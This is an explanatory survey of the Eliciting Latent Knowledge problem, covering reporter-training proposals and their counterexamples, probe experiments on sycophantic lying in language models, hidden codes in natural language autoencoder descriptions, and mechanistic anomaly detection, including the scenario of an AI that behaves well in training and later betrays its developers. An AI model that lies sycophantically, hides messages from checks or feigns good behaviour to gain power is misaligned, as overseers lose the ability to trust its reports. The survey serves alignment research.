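**Continuity.** One could penalise a reporter for giving very different answers when the predictor's activations are very similar. In a series of thefts, for example, a robber might put a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. If the tenth screen is the first to go up entirely between two camera frames, the simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond. The translator describes the ninth and tenth thefts in almost the same way, because they are almost the same. Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, was the only winner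 listed for this idea.

This works only if similar activations represent similar situations. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence changes it only slightly but greatly alters its meaning, so the translator's answers would also change sharply. The world can also be discontinuous, as when a slight difference in a ball's momentum leads to a very different position a few seconds later.

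**A sequence of reporters.** Other winners proposed to train a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and to penalise only the *change* from one reporter to the next. For a simple enough predictor, translation may be the way to answer questions that incurs the smallest penalty. In the earlier example's terms, each step then adds a little to n, and updating the translator incurs a penalty of c times that increase. Switching to a simulator would incur a penalty of about H all at once. If the steps were small, training could keep the translator far beyond the crossover point.

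ARC replies that a predictor may acquire a new way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it might go from tracking cells to tracking gliders. The predictor can phase in the new method gradually, giving it a weight of 1% at first, but the reporter needs a complete new translation from the start. If that takes more than H, the smaller step is to simulate a human for the new method and keep translating for the old one. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor happened to store them.

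**Better and better evaluators.** Let H(n) be the judgment of the nth in a series of increasingly careful evaluators, which is correct if n is large enough. (This H is unrelated to the cost above.) Some entrants proposed training on H(1) to H(N), hoping that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. ARC did not list this proposal among the winning families. If the data do not record which evaluator gave which label, the reporter may learn to predict H(M) for some M greater than N. The Mth evaluator is better than any in the training set but can still be fooled.

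This can't happen if each judgment is labelled with its n, because the reporter then has to reproduce each evaluator's particular mistakes. But the simplest way to do that is to model how the data was produced. If the reporter is asked for the judgment of evaluator one million, and no such evaluator could have taken part, it may treat the number as a typo and predict what someone would have written in that case.

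The remaining families mostly restrict how the reporter and the predictor exchange information.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer activations | The simulator needs the observations, the translator only the relevant facts | What a human will believe may depend on fewer activations than the truth does |
| Compression of the predictor's state | It discards details that reveal what a human will see | The tightest compression may keep only what a human would believe |
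| Causal interventions: change one answer, rerun the predictor, check the rest | A translator's other answers should change plausibly | The reporter reads the change as a code and simulates a human imagining it |
| The human model as a subroutine of the predictor | Simulated beliefs save the predictor no work | The predictor describes a fictional world containing a computer that runs the calculation it needs |

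ARC is unsure whether the counterexample to compression is computationally feasible, since the most direct version requires listing every possible world. It expects that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and do something closer to simulation in others.

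## Applying the distinction to language models, and objections to it

To find out which reporter training has produced, researchers need questions on which the truth differs from the answer an evaluator expects. They train the reporter on questions where the two agree, then check which one its answers match when the two differ. In experiments on language models, the reporter is usually a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Unlike the owner of the SmartVault, the experimenters know the right answers, so they can score the probe.

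### Probes that look for the truth

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model answers correctly if the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes systematic errors if the name is "Bob". In the addition set, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

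The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the model's output is wrong. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best kind still recovered 75%.

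These percentages are based on AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0. In the harder test, the untruthful baseline averaged 0.53 and the truthful one 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap means a score of about 0.79.

Nothing in the training data favoured the truth over the model's output, yet the probes mostly tracked the truth. This supports the optimistic view that honesty will carry over from easy questions to hard ones. But a linear probe is too simple to compute Bob's answer itself, though a larger reporter could. The probe can only read what the model has already computed, and in the middle layers, where the probes were most reliable, the model may not have computed Bob's answer yet.

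Bob's errors also follow an artificial rule. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied errors closer to a human simulator's, in which a model says what the user believes or expects. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The researchers then built two harder datasets:

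- *Sycophantic lying.* They asked the model science and mathematics questions to learn its own answers. Then they asked again, adding that the user was an expert and favoured a particular answer. The model lies if it drops its own answer for the user's.
- *Expectation-inverted lying.* They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

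Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on either dataset. On the sycophancy data, they could barely detect when the model had abandoned its own answer. The labels in the expectation-inverted data are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probes did neither reliably.

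When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets, it did well on all of them. The model's activations therefore contain a signal that separates sycophantic lies from honest answers, but training on ordinary facts does not find it. The researchers needed labelled examples of sycophantic lies, which developers would not have in the cases that ELK is about. Ying and colleagues can also predict almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer to a new domain by measuring how similar it is to a probe trained there, but this also requires labels from the new domain.

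Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, seems to make the problem worse. Before post-training, probes for ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with a score of 0.74 in both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Afterwards, the scores were 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. We would expect this drop if post-training rewards agreement with evaluators, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show which part of post-training is responsible.

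It is also unclear whether the shared signal is what the model *knows*. ARC expects knowledge to help a model predict, but when Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the direction common to all domains, its answers became slightly worse. Pushing them along directions specific to one domain made it more confident in correct answers.

### Two newer methods and ARC's counterexamples

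Two methods from 2026 resemble prize entries that ARC had already found ways to break. This comparison is an interpretation, and neither research group reports it as a result.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tell a model during training how good its evaluator is. At deployment, they tell it that the evaluator is better than any in training. In their main test, the model sees a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and says whether the answer is correct. If the user is wrong, the model earns a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s is the simulated evaluator's suggestibility. During training, s lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label in the prompt gives its value. At deployment, the label is 0%.

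Wrong agreement fell from 47.9% without labels to 21.6% with them, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffled labels did not help. The results with labels are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to follow the label in six of them and remained sycophantic, like the original model, in the other three.

This experiment does not rule out ARC's counterexample, a reporter that learns to copy each evaluator's mistakes, because the evaluators here always know whether each sum is right. Some of them also reward agreement, but the truthful answer earns more whenever s is below 1. In training, the model therefore meets evaluators who favour the truth on every sum, and it only has to treat the 0% evaluator the same way.

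The reward may also explain why training without labels achieved so little. If the values of s are spread evenly, they average 1, so a model that cannot see the label receives the same average reward for agreeing with a wrong sum as for correcting it. The original model's rate of agreeing with wrong sums was 47.4%, and the reward provided no incentive to change it. A test of ARC's counterexample would need evaluators who each overlook some errors, and would check whether the model reports errors that *all* of them overlooked.

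Harris and colleagues' other experiment has a similar limitation. They trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. But the original model scored 82.0% on the same request before any of this training. The labels may have protected an ability the model already had, which is useful but easier than eliciting a judgement better than any evaluator's.

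The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues resemble the prize entries that reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Both models first train on ordinary summaries of text, which helps keep the descriptions readable. The reconstructions typically capture 30–40% of the variation in the activations after this initial training, and 60–80% after full training.

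The known danger is that the descriptions could contain a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow over training, which is good evidence against a code in the phrasing for these models.

The paraphrase test is not evidence against the harder kind of code, which lies in the choice of claims that nobody can check, because a paraphrase keeps those claims. The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate stays roughly flat during training. Deleting false claims that were related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, although the trend was noisy. A false statement can therefore earn reward by helping the second model. This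 may be harmless, since a description that names the wrong king can still convey the right dynasty.

Claims about a model's beliefs are harder to check than claims about its text because nobody can observe the beliefs, so the researchers relied on indirect tests. For example, the descriptions mentioned evaluations more often when the model was taking a test than when it was serving real users. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers later found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The descriptions are useful for finding leads like this one, but a developer who could not follow up the lead would still have to worry about the harder code.

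### Could an honest translator still mislead?

A critic writing from the standpoint of mathematical logic argues that excluding every human simulator would not be enough, because a reporter's answers can be true without having their intended meaning. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which says what its words refer to. Training a reporter amounts to searching for an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes the teacher's answers true. There may be many such interpretations, and only one gives "diamond" its intended meaning.

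For example, the predictor might have one variable for whether the diamond is in the room and another for whether the camera will show a diamond. The two variables always match in easy cases. Suppose a reporter maps the words "the diamond is in the room" to the camera variable. It reads the predictor's state accurately, contains no model of human reasoning and fits every label, but it misses every well-hidden theft.

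The critic also describes a more elaborate reporter, which predicts what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true, but not that a particular neural network has the right structure to supply one. It is therefore uncertain how often training could find such a reporter.

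The simpler version of the problem seems to occur in real networks. After removing the directions common to all their datasets, Ying and colleagues still found directions that separated true from false statements in one domain but did little better than chance in the others. Each of these directions is an interpretation of "true" that fits only one set of labels.

ARC's discussion of ontology answers part of the objection. Christiano and colleagues require the translator's function f to connect variables that stand for the same thing in the world, so the reporter that reads the camera variable is not a direct translator. The breaker could also use that reporter as a counterexample. The objection is still correct that there are more than two reporters to worry about. A regularizer that penalized only the simulation of human reasoning could select the camera reporter.

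ARC leaves open how anyone would recognise the right f. The critic suggests training the reporter on the judgements of experts who study the inside of neural networks, and tracing each of the predictor's concepts from when it first forms. The history of a concept might show what it refers to, much as we know what "Neptune" refers to because astronomers gave a planet that name. This would add information that labels about the vault do not contain. But the critic admits that the reporter would also learn the experts' systematic mistakes. It might then simulate the experts instead of the vault's owner.

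### ARC's turn to explanations

ARC moved towards studying why a predictor makes its forecasts. It no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, sets out this alternative.

The researchers would collect cases in which the diamond looks safe and really is. They would then try to explain, from the predictor's weights, why it forecasts a steady image of a diamond. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the forecast image is just as steady, but the reason is now that the thief has copied the diamond's appearance. A mechanistic anomaly detector would flag that the reason has changed, even though the footage looks the same.

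This could also tell the two reporters apart when they give the same answer. The translator's answer matches the footage because both depend on what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, whereas the simulator works out its answer from the footage. An explanation of the match would therefore show which reporter gave the answer.

The predictor may have many reasons for forecasting a safe-looking diamond, and nobody will have labelled them as good or bad. ARC proposes choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of training cases that could involve tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases might be the full set of good reasons. A new case is suspicious if at least one such set does not explain it. The table gives two invented training sets, with ε = 1%.

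| Why the diamond looks safe | Many attempted thefts | Few attempted thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.4% |
| The AI stops a thief | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If there are many attempted thefts, a set of reasons can reach 99% only if it includes both "nobody tries" and "the AI stops a thief". The detector then correctly accepts a successful defence and flags tampering. If there are few attempted thefts, "nobody tries" reaches 99% by itself, so the detector flags a successful defence as well as tampering.

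ARC's suggested remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI stops a thief, the camera and plate readings both look normal because the diamond is still there. If a thief tampers with both sensors, each reading looks normal for a separate reason. The detector could look for where the causes of the two readings meet.

Experiments on simple versions of anomaly detection have had mixed results. Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to the probe outputs on Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found no detector that was effective across all models and tasks. Mallen and colleagues' detector measures how unusual a pattern of probe outputs is and does not explain the model's behaviour,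 so its success or failure is little evidence about whether ARC's more ambitious version would work.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that the ambitious version will work. He published several objections in 2025:

- *Some behaviour has no explanation inside the network.* GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does. An explanation has to accept such facts as given, but if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked" as given, it could miss deception.
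- *The search may explain the wrong things.* A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing about gravity. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory.
- *New situations may cause false alarms.* If a thief attacks with nanobots and the AI defends the diamond with its own, the diamond stays safe for a reason that never occurred in training. The second sensor may not help if the thief also attacks the sensors and the AI has to defend them.
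- *Betrayal may not look unusual.* An AI that behaves well in training to gain power, and later betrays its developers to gain power, has the same reason both times.

Christiano answered some of this in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely computational and to take only facts about the data as given, preferring simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC's method should look for an explanation of it. ARC also no longer tries to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. It hopes to find a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network acquires in training.

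This is a clearer target, and it meets Matolcsi's first two objections in principle, but it may not be achievable. Winer, who works at ARC, wrote in 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe such structure and use it. Winer also lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, "mostly on the back burner", and says that nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture. The objections about false alarms and betrayal therefore remain largely unanswered.

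Christiano's forecasts have become more cautious, though they do not all measure the same thing. In 2021, besides the 50% chance of a worst-case solution, he gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year. When he returned to lead ARC in 2026, he gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, and he put the chance that this is possible below 50%. He still considered the work worthwhile for two reasons. He saw a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and he thought that if ARC's approach was going to fail, there was a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
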